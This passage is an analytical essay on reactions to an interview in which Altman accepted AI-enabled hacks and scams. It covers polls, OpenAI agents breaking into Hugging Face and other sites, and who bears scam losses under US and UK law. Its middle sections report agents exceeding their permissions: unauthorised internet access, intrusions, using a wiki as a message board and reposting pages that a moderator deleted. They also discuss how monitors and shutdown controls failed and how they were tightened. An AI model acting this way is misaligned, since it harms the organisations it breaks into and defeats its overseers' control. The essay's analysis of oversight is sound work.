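| NBC News | 27 Feb–3 Mar | 1,000 registered voters | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, or the opposite | 57% | 34% | — |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 Mar | 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | — |
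| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Verasight | 13–18 May | 1,000 | Agree or disagree: "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks" | 37% | 35% | 27% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Whether more use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
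| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 Oct | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | — |

The results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Verasight asked people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement, and the result was a tie within the margin of error of 3.2 points. Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer, and more than half of respondents chose it. Citing only one poll can therefore mislead. Verasight's suggests that Americans are evenly divided, but in Pew's, concern beats excitement by more than five to one. The safest conclusion is that critics of AI outnumber enthusiasts and that a large group in between sees both sides.

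Gallup's results show little support for Altman's forecast that AI will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. Only 9% of respondents thought AI does more good than harm at all. But they were judging AI as it was in May, so they could have been right then even if Altman's forecast proves correct.

None of these polls asked about the remark. The ABC News poll is the only one taken after it, but it cannot show whether Altman changed anybody's mind because there is no earlier reading of the same question. Gallup's trend suggests that most of the decline in opinion came before the remark. The share seeing more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% by May 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. "Backlash" is a fair word for what happened to AI's reputation over the year, but the evidence for a backlash against the interview itself is a handful of posts.

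In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) four days before the interview. Commenting on it, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Altman was willing to tolerate some of the harm that worried people most. But a high risk is not necessarily a grave one, and the same people might well agree that extinction would be worse than any number of scams.

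### What the charge of self-interest establishes

Altman has an obvious interest in light regulation. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that delay products would hurt its prospects. But Altman's interest doesn't settle whether his claim that AI will do far more good than harm is true.

A speaker's interest does change how much their word is worth as evidence. Suppose a listener begins undecided, at 50%, and thinks that the head of an AI company would defend the technology 95 times in 100 if it did far more good than harm, and 90 times in 100 if it did not. Hearing the defence should then move the listener to about 51%. Altman would have said much the same thing either way, so his remark is hardly informative. Since he gave no figures for his "orders of magnitude", a listener who discounts his word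 has very little else by which to judge the claim.

The same reasoning makes Altman's concession more believable. An executive who wants customers and investors would rather not announce that hacks and scams are coming, so when he does, he probably means it. OpenAI stood to sell protection against hacks, which weakens the point a little. Still, it is slightly odd that people ridiculed the half of the remark they had most reason to trust.

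Marcus has interests too, including a reputation as AI's leading sceptic and a reason to retaliate for an old insult. Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of AI has some interest in the debate, so that alone is not enough reason to dismiss what they say.

Altman responded by defending his character. ThePrint reports that he told Time there was a "caricature" of him as a man who ignores safety and is "just trying to make revenue go up", and said he had been consistent through OpenAI's ten years. He may well be sincere, but a sincere person can still have a conflict of interest, just as an honest judge steps aside from a case involving a company whose shares she owns. The usual remedy is to have someone without a stake check the work. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety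 standards for AI companies, and OpenAI itself had endorsed outside evaluators.

The complaint about fairness holds even if Altman's forecast is right. A hundred dollars of benefit for every dollar of harm is an excellent ratio for the world, but it doesn't help someone who lost the dollar and received none of the hundred. In the ABC News poll, Americans split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. Marcus's division between "us" and "you" is therefore too simple, since many of the people he was speaking for think AI is good for them.

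## The objection that OpenAI's own agents had caused harm

Futurism and TechSpot criticized OpenAI's record more than Altman's motives. Altman asked society to tolerate hacks less than three months after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another company's systems. Futurism's Tangermann called the remark a "bizarre missive" and mentioned it alongside the break-ins and a recent halt in OpenAI's training. TechSpot wrote that things had "really started to look bleak" once OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

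Neither article turned this into an argument, but it supports a good one. Altman defended a trade in which the public gets wide access to AI and puts up with some people abusing it. The break-ins came from agents that OpenAI was running in its own training and tests, not from public access. OpenAI would have had to spend time and money to contain them better, but ChatGPT users would have lost nothing. Altman could answer that slower research also delays the benefits, which is true, but a delay of some weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the one he said he was refusing.

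### What the agents did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reports that Altman called it "a significant security incident".

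The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 separate actions, according to a Hugging Face analysis described in Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, says a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff allowed the test to continue. An internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before the alert. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

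日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures, reports that OpenAI began handling the problem as a security incident on 5 July, after an internal service that the agents had been misusing broke down. By Hugging Face's dates, the attack on its systems began four days later.

Other cases came to light over the following weeks. In June, agents doing research for OpenAI's training and tests had used the websites of four Australian government bodies in unauthorised ways. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. Zahn writes in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI found this activity in mid-August and told the agencies between 10 and 24 September. OpenAI says the agents saw no individual patient, medical or crime records. TechSpot's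 *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says the only confirmed unauthorised access was to a portal for Medicare statistics, and that the agents' dealings with the other sites involved public information.

In early September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also been using a German programming wiki as a message board. When a moderator began deleting their pages, one agent posted a backup page for the others. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Eight days later, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described research that pointed to further undisclosed cases, including one involving the University of New Mexico and a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange that same month.

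Just before Altman's interview, headlines reported that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Reuters, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). The figure counts notices sent by 26 September, and OpenAI says a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed". Some notices concern agents that posted spam on a website, and OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the data was meant to be public. So nobody has shown that its agents hacked 100 organisations. TechSpot wrote in its story on the remark that there had been "hundreds more incidents" since Hugging Face, but this evidence doesn't show that either, and the Australian cases came before Hugging Face. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected to send more notices,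 but it had found nothing else on the scale of the July intrusion.

OpenAI twice stopped work because of these problems. On 18 August it said it had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest model for two weeks, and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

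The other pause began on 20 September, when an agent in training got out to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

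Tangermann attributes this pause to signs of dangerous behaviour in the next model, apparently confusing it with a separate decision to delay a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The point about timing is sound, though. Stanciuc notes that the Politico interview covered the White House accord of 29 September, so Altman spoke either during the pause or within three days of its end.

### A hack or a loss of control?

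The Hugging Face case is the obvious test of Altman's distinction between a tolerable "major hack" and an unacceptable loss of control, and it helps to compare it with the other cases.

| Date in 2026 | Where the agents went | What OpenAI had set them to do | How it ended | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June | A German programming wiki | — | Activity stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site | Unwanted pages for moderators to delete |
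| June | Australian government websites | Research, for example on medicine spending | OpenAI found it in mid-August | Unauthorised access to a statistics portal |
| 9–13 July | Hugging Face | A test of hacking ability | Hugging Face detected and contained it | Access to some internal datasets and several credentials |
| 20 September | An outside chatbot | A training task that used search | OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours | — |

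A dash marks a point not established.

The Hugging Face intrusion was both a "hack", which describes what happened to the victim, and a "loss of control", which describes what happened between the developer and its AI system. Even when a loss of control does little damage, the authorities have reason to investigate why it happened.

OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and that they went beyond their intended limits despite the controls in place. So people were no longer directing the agents in any useful sense, but OpenAI could probably have stopped them. Its staff looked at the alert on 27 June and chose to let the test continue, which suggests that they misjudged the situation while they could still shut the agents down. This counts against calling what happened in July a *serious* loss of control,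 if that means an AI nobody can shut down. It is not very reassuring, however, because being able to shut an AI down only helps if somebody knows when to do it. Hugging Face had to detect and contain the attack without knowing whose agents it was fighting.

Altman's own rule, that people should accept risks that are bounded and understood, gives a mixed result here. The damage turned out to be limited, but deciding whether to accept a risk requires considering what else could have happened. The staff who let the test run on 27 June evidently did not understand the risk they were taking. Amodei feared that the same kind of lapse with a more capable swarm could do vastly more damage. OpenAI's August report came close to agreeing when it called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, which implies that something worse could follow.

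Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. A lack of malice makes OpenAI less blameworthy, but it does not make the event less worrying, because a criminal hack at least involves a person whom the police can arrest and whose aims people can guess.

Altman was most likely thinking of criminals who use OpenAI's products, not of the company's own agents. His list of acceptable harms mentioned misuse and scams, and he went straight on to what "people" would do with AI. OpenAI's conduct fits this reading, since a company that regarded break-ins by its agents as acceptable would hardly have halted its most valuable work twice. So the critics go too far if they mean that he asked the world to put up with more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But his omission of OpenAI's agents matters, because the company's most conspicuous failure of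 the year was both a major hack and a lapse of control.

### What a usable line would have to specify

OpenAI already had a numerical threshold it could have used. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 treats a risk as systemic if a single foreseeable incident could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. That threshold doesn't fully settle the company's view, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* also says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

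A threshold in deaths and dollars is clear, and the known damage at Hugging Face falls far below it. But how the threshold applies depends on what "could" means. If it refers only to the damage an agent did, the threshold is useless as a warning, because an AI system might escape its developer's control many times before it caused a billion dollars in harm. If it includes what a similar agent might have done with more ability or worse luck, someone has to estimate that harm, and reasonable people will differ widely.

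A workable line would therefore need to depend on control as well as damage. One fairly simple measure of control is how long the developer takes to notice that an agent has gone somewhere forbidden, and then to stop it. The Australian cases in June did little known harm, and differed little in damage from the 20 September incident. But June was far worse by this measure, because OpenAI did not discover what its agents had done until mid-August, whereas on 20 September it noticed within 15 minutes.

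Whoever draws the line would also have to decide whether small incidents should be counted together. A rule about a single incident would never apply to a hundred minor ones, even if together they showed that a company could not contain its agents.

Finally, there has to be a set response when an agent exceeds its permissions, regardless of who is on duty. If OpenAI had had a rule to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, it would have had to stop when its own team saw this happen, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, without first estimating the odds of catastrophe. Such a rule would produce false alarms and annoy researchers, but it would deprive the public of almost nothing, so Altman's argument about access gives no reason to reject it.

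### Who was demanding answers

The New York City Council held its hearing on AI safety on 5 October, the day after Politico published the interview. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, notes that the hearing followed a string of break-ins by AI agents, some at federal agencies. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent witnesses, and former employees of the leading laboratories testified. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's call to slow down. He told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

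*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

"Flippant" seems harsh for an honest admission, but the answer has a gap in its reasoning. If even a 1% risk is unacceptable, a company that keeps training must believe its own risk is lower, so the number matters a great deal. Dwyer did at least go further than Altman, who had spoken only of a 10% risk.

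Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case that we can keep [them] under human control", a standard that does not need a percentage. It is stricter and more useful than anything Altman told Politico, because a developer has to meet it before an accident happens. OpenAI should not have run the July test as it did by that standard.

The council was considering requiring outside approval for AI systems used in the city and giving whistleblowers a share of fines, but a city can do little about how a company in San Francisco trains its models. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards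 and privacy. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

Both authorities have powers to act, but their laws don't fit these events well. The commission in Washington looks for unfair or deceptive practices, and Hugging Face was not a customer whom OpenAI had misled about a chatbot. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI Act. If they are right, the Act covers a model once the public can use it, but not during the testing in which OpenAI's agents did their damage.

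### OpenAI's answer in November

OpenAI had begun to answer the objection before Altman made his remark. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI answered more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out three stages for a model (research, use by staff and public release) and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next.

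The new research rules respond to what went wrong. According to 日本時事新聞, frontier models now train without an internet connection. OpenAI monitors all their work and keeps testing the barriers by having its own strongest models try to break them. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts the security team and halts the work. A central control can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

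The automatic halt is the most valuable of these measures because it does not depend on a decision that people got wrong in June. Stopping in 35 seconds rather than two and a half hours is a great improvement, but somebody still has to give the order. A faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call saw no need to use it.

OpenAI says that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, and that Hugging Face showed that isolation alone cannot hold a highly capable model either. It therefore uses several layers of protection, each meant to catch what another misses. This is sensible engineering, but it also supports OpenAI's critics, because it is an admission that the "extremely strong case" Dwyer described has to rest on a combination of measures, none of which is enough by itself. Research can also be more demanding than ordinary use. OpenAI's example is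 the 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

The offline rule also stops applying once staff start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies on testing the model's behaviour beforehand and monitoring it afterwards. Those measures may well be enough, but an agent that misbehaves at this stage can reach much more than it could in training.

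The statement therefore answers the charge that OpenAI expected everybody else to absorb the harm, because the company took on costs of its own and changed the practices that had failed. It doesn't set the limit on tolerable harm that Altman left out, since its three stages sort models only by who can use them. As for making amends, OpenAI offered Australia credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence. Delangue had asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences and to publish the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

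The answer is weakest on outside oversight. After the July attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profit groups that study AI risk. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's new rules provide for outside testing of its most capable models before public release, but these agents caused harm long before that stage. Altman's September promise to give outside testers the same access as staff would help close this gap if it covers models in training.

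Disclosure has the same weakness. Fortune writes that OpenAI apparently chose not to reveal the episode on the German wiki, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. Under the new policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI says it will also look for such cases. If employees disagree about whether to publish, OpenAI's own safety advisory group decides.

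## The personal-finance question of who pays for AI-enabled scams

On 6 October, two days after the interview, the business newsletter The Business Index asked "whose bill is it?" about the scams Altman was prepared to tolerate (*Sam Altman Says AI Scams and Hacks Are a Price Worth Paying*, 2026). It warned readers who run a business that they might well have to pay. Personal-finance writers were already asking much the same question about households. On 30 September, Thoelcke (2026) told readers of the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., in *Banks Say You Authorized It*, that US rules protect people when a thief takes their money but not when a thief talks them into sending it.

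Payment law already determines who bears the loss from a scam. In the United States, that is usually the victim for the kind of scam that voice cloning makes easier. Answering the question of who pays, unlike judging the charge of self-interest, doesn't require guessing at Altman's motives.

### How much people lose

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public, and its report on 2025 was the first to separate out complaints that mention AI. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, losses of all kinds totaled $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, and losses from complaints that mention AI totaled $893 million. The narrower figure for online fraud comes from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The averages in the last column are losses divided by complaints.

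| FBI category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | About $20,700 |
| Online fraud | About 453,000 | $17.7 billion | About $39,100 |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | About $39,900 |

AI therefore appears in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. On average, a complaint that mentions AI involves almost exactly as much money as an ordinary online fraud, so these figures don't show that AI makes the typical scam bigger. If AI increases total losses, it probably does so by letting criminals attempt more scams or succeed more often.

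The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different mixes of crime. Investment scams cost $8.6 billion, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and $632 million of that involved AI. Investment schemes account for about 71% of AI-linked losses but only about half of all fraud losses. All other AI-linked fraud cost about $261 million, including the "family in distress" calls in a cloned voice that AARP, the American association for older people, describes.

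AARP also reports that older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, or 39%. That is only slightly larger than their share of losses from all online crime. HSToday reports that Americans over 60 lost about $7.7 billion in 2025, or 37% of the total. Older people were already the main target before voice cloning was possible.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts fraud losses separately from the FBI. AARP reports that the FTC's 2025 figure for investment scams was $7.9 billion, which is close to the FBI's. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme Frontline, gives a record $15.9 billion in reported losses from all fraud. That number matches neither of the FBI's totals and is most likely the FTC's. Adding the two agencies' figures together could double-count losses, since one victim may complain to both.

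Both counts are too low because they include only people who complain, and many victims don't. One man, whom the Associated Press investigation calls Simon, lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. The investigation also cites loss estimates of more than $500 billion a year. If those estimates cover the same kinds of loss as the $15.9 billion, victims report only about $3 of every $100 they lose. Even if they don't, the gap is too wide for the official totals to be a reliable measure of how much fraud there is.

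The AI figure is also weak because it counts a complaint only if the victim mentions AI. Someone who falls for a good voice clone may never learn that it was one, and the reader of a well-written email cannot tell whether a criminal or a chatbot wrote it. According to iTnews, the FBI acknowledges that its AI figures could be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling".

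That is probably right for the money lost in scams that used AI. But the total may also include scams that didn't use it. A fake fund that promises profits from an AI trading program will lead to a complaint that mentions AI, even if the criminals did everything by hand. And some scams that did use AI would have succeeded without it. Bacon (2026), in *AI is giving hackers an edge*, writes that Americans lost the $893 million "from AI-related crimes", which is fair as long as readers don't take "related" to mean "caused".

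### Who bears a loss under American rules

The main American law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through Regulation E. Under it, who bears the loss depends on who made the transfer. If someone other than the account holder makes an electronic transfer without permission, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank must bear most of the loss. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. Customers who leave a fraudulent transfer on their statement unreported for more than 60 days can also lose whatever the thief takes after that point.

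An authorised payment is one that the account holder makes personally, even if a criminal tricked them into it. The Act gives customers no general right to get that money back. Thoelcke calls this a "loophole", but it is closer to the law's basic design than to a drafting error. Congress wrote the Act when the obvious danger was a stolen cash card.

Thoelcke's main point still holds. Banks have spent decades making accounts harder to break into, so criminals often find it easier to persuade the customer to make the payment. A convincing copy of a relative's voice makes that even easier. AI therefore probably shifts some theft from the kind banks must repay to the kind they don't have to, which would leave victims worse off even if total theft stayed the same.

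Some scams fall in between, because the thief makes the transfer but the customer was tricked into handing over the password or security code. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access by fraud, but people were still arguing about this in late 2026. In *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, Singleton (2026) discussed a recent case under the Act about whether a bank must cover such a loss when it has done nothing wrong. Singleton, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned policymakers against making banks pay.

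A lawsuit against PNC Bank raises the opposite possibility, that a bank might owe money because it did something wrong. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old customer, lost $390,000 in a scam that began with a fake bill for antivirus software and involved gold coins. PNC says it had no obligation to step in. Place (2026) reports in *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*, published in the trade newspaper American Banker, that a state judge has let the case go forward. Maas may now try to prove that PNC should pay, but the judge has not ruled that it must. Place's summary of the case does not suggest that the criminals used AI.

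Singleton's objection would not refute Maas's claim. A bank is arguably at fault if it ignores an elderly customer emptying his savings in a pattern it has seen many times before, so even someone who opposes liability without fault could want that bank to pay.

In practice, victims do better than the law alone would suggest. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) also reports that recovery rates are 22 percentage points higher for people who report to their bank than for those who report elsewhere, though 58% of those who reported to their bank did not recover everything. Reporting quickly surely helps, since a bank can sometimes freeze a transfer before the thief withdraws it. But the higher rate may also reflect which victims report to banks. People whose money a thief took directly have both a legal right to a refund and an obvious reason to call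 the bank, so they may make up much of the 42%.

### The British scheme

In Britain, by contrast, the Payment Systems Regulator has since 7 October 2024 required banks and other payment firms to reimburse customers whom criminals trick into authorising payments through Faster Payments, the system behind most British bank transfers. Similar rules apply to CHAPS, which handles larger transfers. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, although it can pause the deadline while it gathers information. The bank that received the stolen money then covers half of the refund.

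The scheme began with these limits:

- The most that a bank has to refund is £85,000 per claim. The regulator had earlier planned a limit of £415,000.
- The bank may keep back up to £100, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam because of, say, illness or bereavement.
- The customer has to claim within 13 months of the last payment.
- The bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud, or who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank. It can't use negligence as a reason to refuse a vulnerable customer.
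- Card payments, cash, cryptocurrency and payments to foreign accounts fall outside the scheme, and so do ordinary disputes with a seller.

Gross negligence is a high bar, so a customer who was merely foolish still gets the money back. This is sensible, because scammers are skilled at getting people to briefly act foolishly.

A British-style rule in America would protect the victims of cloned-voice calls well, but its exclusion of cryptocurrency would leave much of the money lost to AI-linked scams uncovered. Investment schemes make up most of the AI-linked losses in the FBI's count, and AARP notes that investment scammers often direct victims to send money to cryptocurrency wallets or kiosks. Many victims first move money from their bank to a trading account in their own name, which the British rules don't treat as a payment to a criminal.

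### One loss of $8,000 in three versions

Much depends on these rules, as an invented example shows. A retired woman answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson, crying. The caller says he has crashed a car, the police are holding him, and he needs $8,000 for bail tonight. A criminal has cloned the grandson's voice from a video he posted online.

In the first version, the woman has an account at an American bank. The caller says he can arrange the payment himself if she reads out the security code just sent to her phone. She does, and he uses it to get into her account and send the $8,000. The next morning she rings her real grandson, then the bank. On the ordinary reading of Regulation E, the transfer is unauthorised, so she loses at most $50 and her bank bears the rest. If embarrassment had made her wait a week, she could have lost $500. The bank might also dispute her claim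 because she gave away the code.

In the second version, the caller gives her an account number and she makes the transfer herself. She believes the same lie, told in the same voice, and reports it just as quickly. But because she sent the money herself, her bank owes her nothing and she loses all $8,000.

In the third version she lives in Britain and sends the equivalent, about £6,000 at $1.33 to the pound, to another British account by Faster Payments. Her bank refunds her, minus up to £100, and the bank that held the thief's account pays half of the refund.

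The figures in the table apply if nobody recovers anything from the thief, the woman meets the conditions for each claim, and each bank pays only what it has to. The British figures are in dollars.

| Version | The victim pays | Her bank pays | The thief's bank pays | The AI developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank, thief moves the money | $50, or up to $500 if she reports late | $7,950, or as little as $7,500 | $0 | $0 |
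| US bank, victim sends the money | $8,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| UK bank, victim sends the money | $0 to $133 | $3,934 to $4,000 | $3,934 to $4,000 | $0 |

The developer of the voice-cloning tool pays nothing in any version, because payment law deals only with customers and payment firms. The woman could try to sue, but she would have to find out which tool the thief used and show that its maker was to blame, which few people would do over $8,000.

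The difference between the first two rows is hard to defend. It is odd to think that a customer who reads six digits to a criminal deserves almost complete protection, while one who types in an account number at the criminal's request deserves none. This holds even though, for most payments, customers should be responsible for what they do with their own money.

### Companies have less protection

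The warning from The Business Index was well founded, because the law protects companies much less than households. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only accounts held for personal or household purposes. State commercial law governs most business transfers, and it can leave a company with the loss even when a thief sent the payment, provided the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to. If a clone of the managing director's voice tricks an accounts clerk into sending the money, the company's position is even worse. Britain's reimbursement scheme covers the smallest businesses and small charities, but not a firm with, say, 40 employees.

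There is some sense in this, because a company can require two people to approve each large payment and can tell staff to call the director back on a known number, whatever the caller says. A frightened grandparent has no one else who must approve the payment. But a 40-person building firm isn't much better than a household at detecting a cloned voice, and one bad transfer could cost it a month's wages.

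In these examples, banks pay when a thief moves a household's money. Households and companies usually bear the loss in the cases where AI helps scammers most, and AI companies don't have to pay anything.

### Can one accept scams and still compensate the victims?

Altman said he would not trade away AI's benefits for a promise of "zero scams". That position does not require victims to bear the losses, so it is wrong to object to it on that ground. Countries allow cars but make drivers carry insurance, and someone could likewise agree with Altman about scams and support a British refund scheme for victims.

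A weaker version of this argument is more convincing. Altman gave a reason for accepting the harm but, as reported, named no one who would pay for it. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the people who gained from it *could* compensate the people who lost and still come out ahead, even if they never did so. Critics have objected ever since that compensation nobody pays is little comfort to the losers. If Altman's forecast is correct, AI would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test by a very wide margin, but it would remain unclear whether anyone would compensate the people harmed.

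Altman's claim that AI's benefits exceed its harms by "orders of magnitude" makes it harder to justify not compensating scam victims. If AI does a hundred times as much good as harm, and both can be measured in money, then 1% of the gains would cover all of the losses. The more confident he is in his claim, the cheaper compensation should look to him. He can't argue, as someone who thought the benefits barely exceeded the harms could, that there is nothing left over for the victims.

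Altman could make two good replies. The first is that most of the gains from AI go to its users, as time saved and questions answered, rather than to OpenAI as money. That is true, so a fair scheme might collect from users as well as developers. The second is that Bordelon had asked about regulation, not refunds, so leaving refunds out of a podcast answer doesn't mean Altman refused to discuss them.

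Who pays for scams affects how many there are. A bank that must refund its customers has more reason to stop suspicious payments than one that doesn't. Altman spoke as though the amount of fraud depended on how freely people could use AI, but it also depends on whether those who could prevent a scam lose money when it succeeds. A country could therefore reduce scams without restricting access to AI by making those who can prevent them bear more of the losses.

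Refunds have limits too. Erin West, a former prosecutor who founded the anti-scam charity Operation Shamrock, told the Associated Press that "what happens after the scam might even be worse than the scam itself." A victim who has stopped answering the phone or can't face their children doesn't recover fully when the money comes back. This is a reason to prefer arrangements that prevent scams over ones that only reimburse victims.

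Compensating people only for *AI-enabled* scams would also be difficult. Suppose two neighbours each lose $8,000 to a caller who pretends to be a grandson. One caller used a voice clone, and the other was a good mimic on a bad line. Refunding only the first neighbour would be strange, and in most cases nobody could tell which caller had used AI. Because 96% of the FBI's recorded losses carry no mention of AI, the administrators of a fund for AI victims alone would spend much of their time arguing about who qualified. A refund rule for tricked customers in general avoids this problem, and the role of AI then matters only in deciding who contributes to the cost.

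### Who could pay, and what each would then do

Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, often argue that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For payment scams, that is frequently the victim's bank. It sees the transfer before the money leaves, can see from its records that the customer has never sent $8,000 to a stranger late at night, and can hold the payment until morning. The British rule improves on this by making the thief's bank pay half of every refund. Thieves need accounts to receive the money, so the rule gives banks a strong reason to look harder at who is opening them.

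Banks already have a commercial reason to act. PYMNTS's *5 Ways Scams Erode Consumers’ Trust in Their Banks* (2026) notes that a fraudulent transaction may take seconds but could permanently damage a customer's confidence in the bank. That risk may explain some of the refunds banks make when no law requires them. But it is a weaker incentive than liability, because customers can't easily tell in advance which bank will treat them well after a scam.

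Making banks liable also has drawbacks. A bank that has to refund scam victims will hold up more legitimate payments, such as a house deposit or a real grandson's rent. It may be tempted to drop customers who look easy to fool, and it will pass some of the cost of refunds on to all its customers in fees. Critics often add that people who expect a refund will be careless. That is plausible for small online purchases, and the £100 deduction is there to discourage it. It is much less plausible for a woman who thinks her grandson is in a police cell, because she isn't thinking about her bank's refund policy.

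Altman has criticised the banks. The Decoder reports that at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 he warned of a "significant, impending fraud crisis" and said it terrified him that some institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity before moving large sums. "That is a crazy thing to still be doing," he said. He was right about voiceprints, and a bank that still relies on them deserves to pay when they fail. But he also said that AI had "fully defeated" most ways of proving identity apart from passwords. Banks then have to buy replacements for systems that worked until the AI industry broke them, so they pay for some of the damage the industry caused even before any customer loses money.

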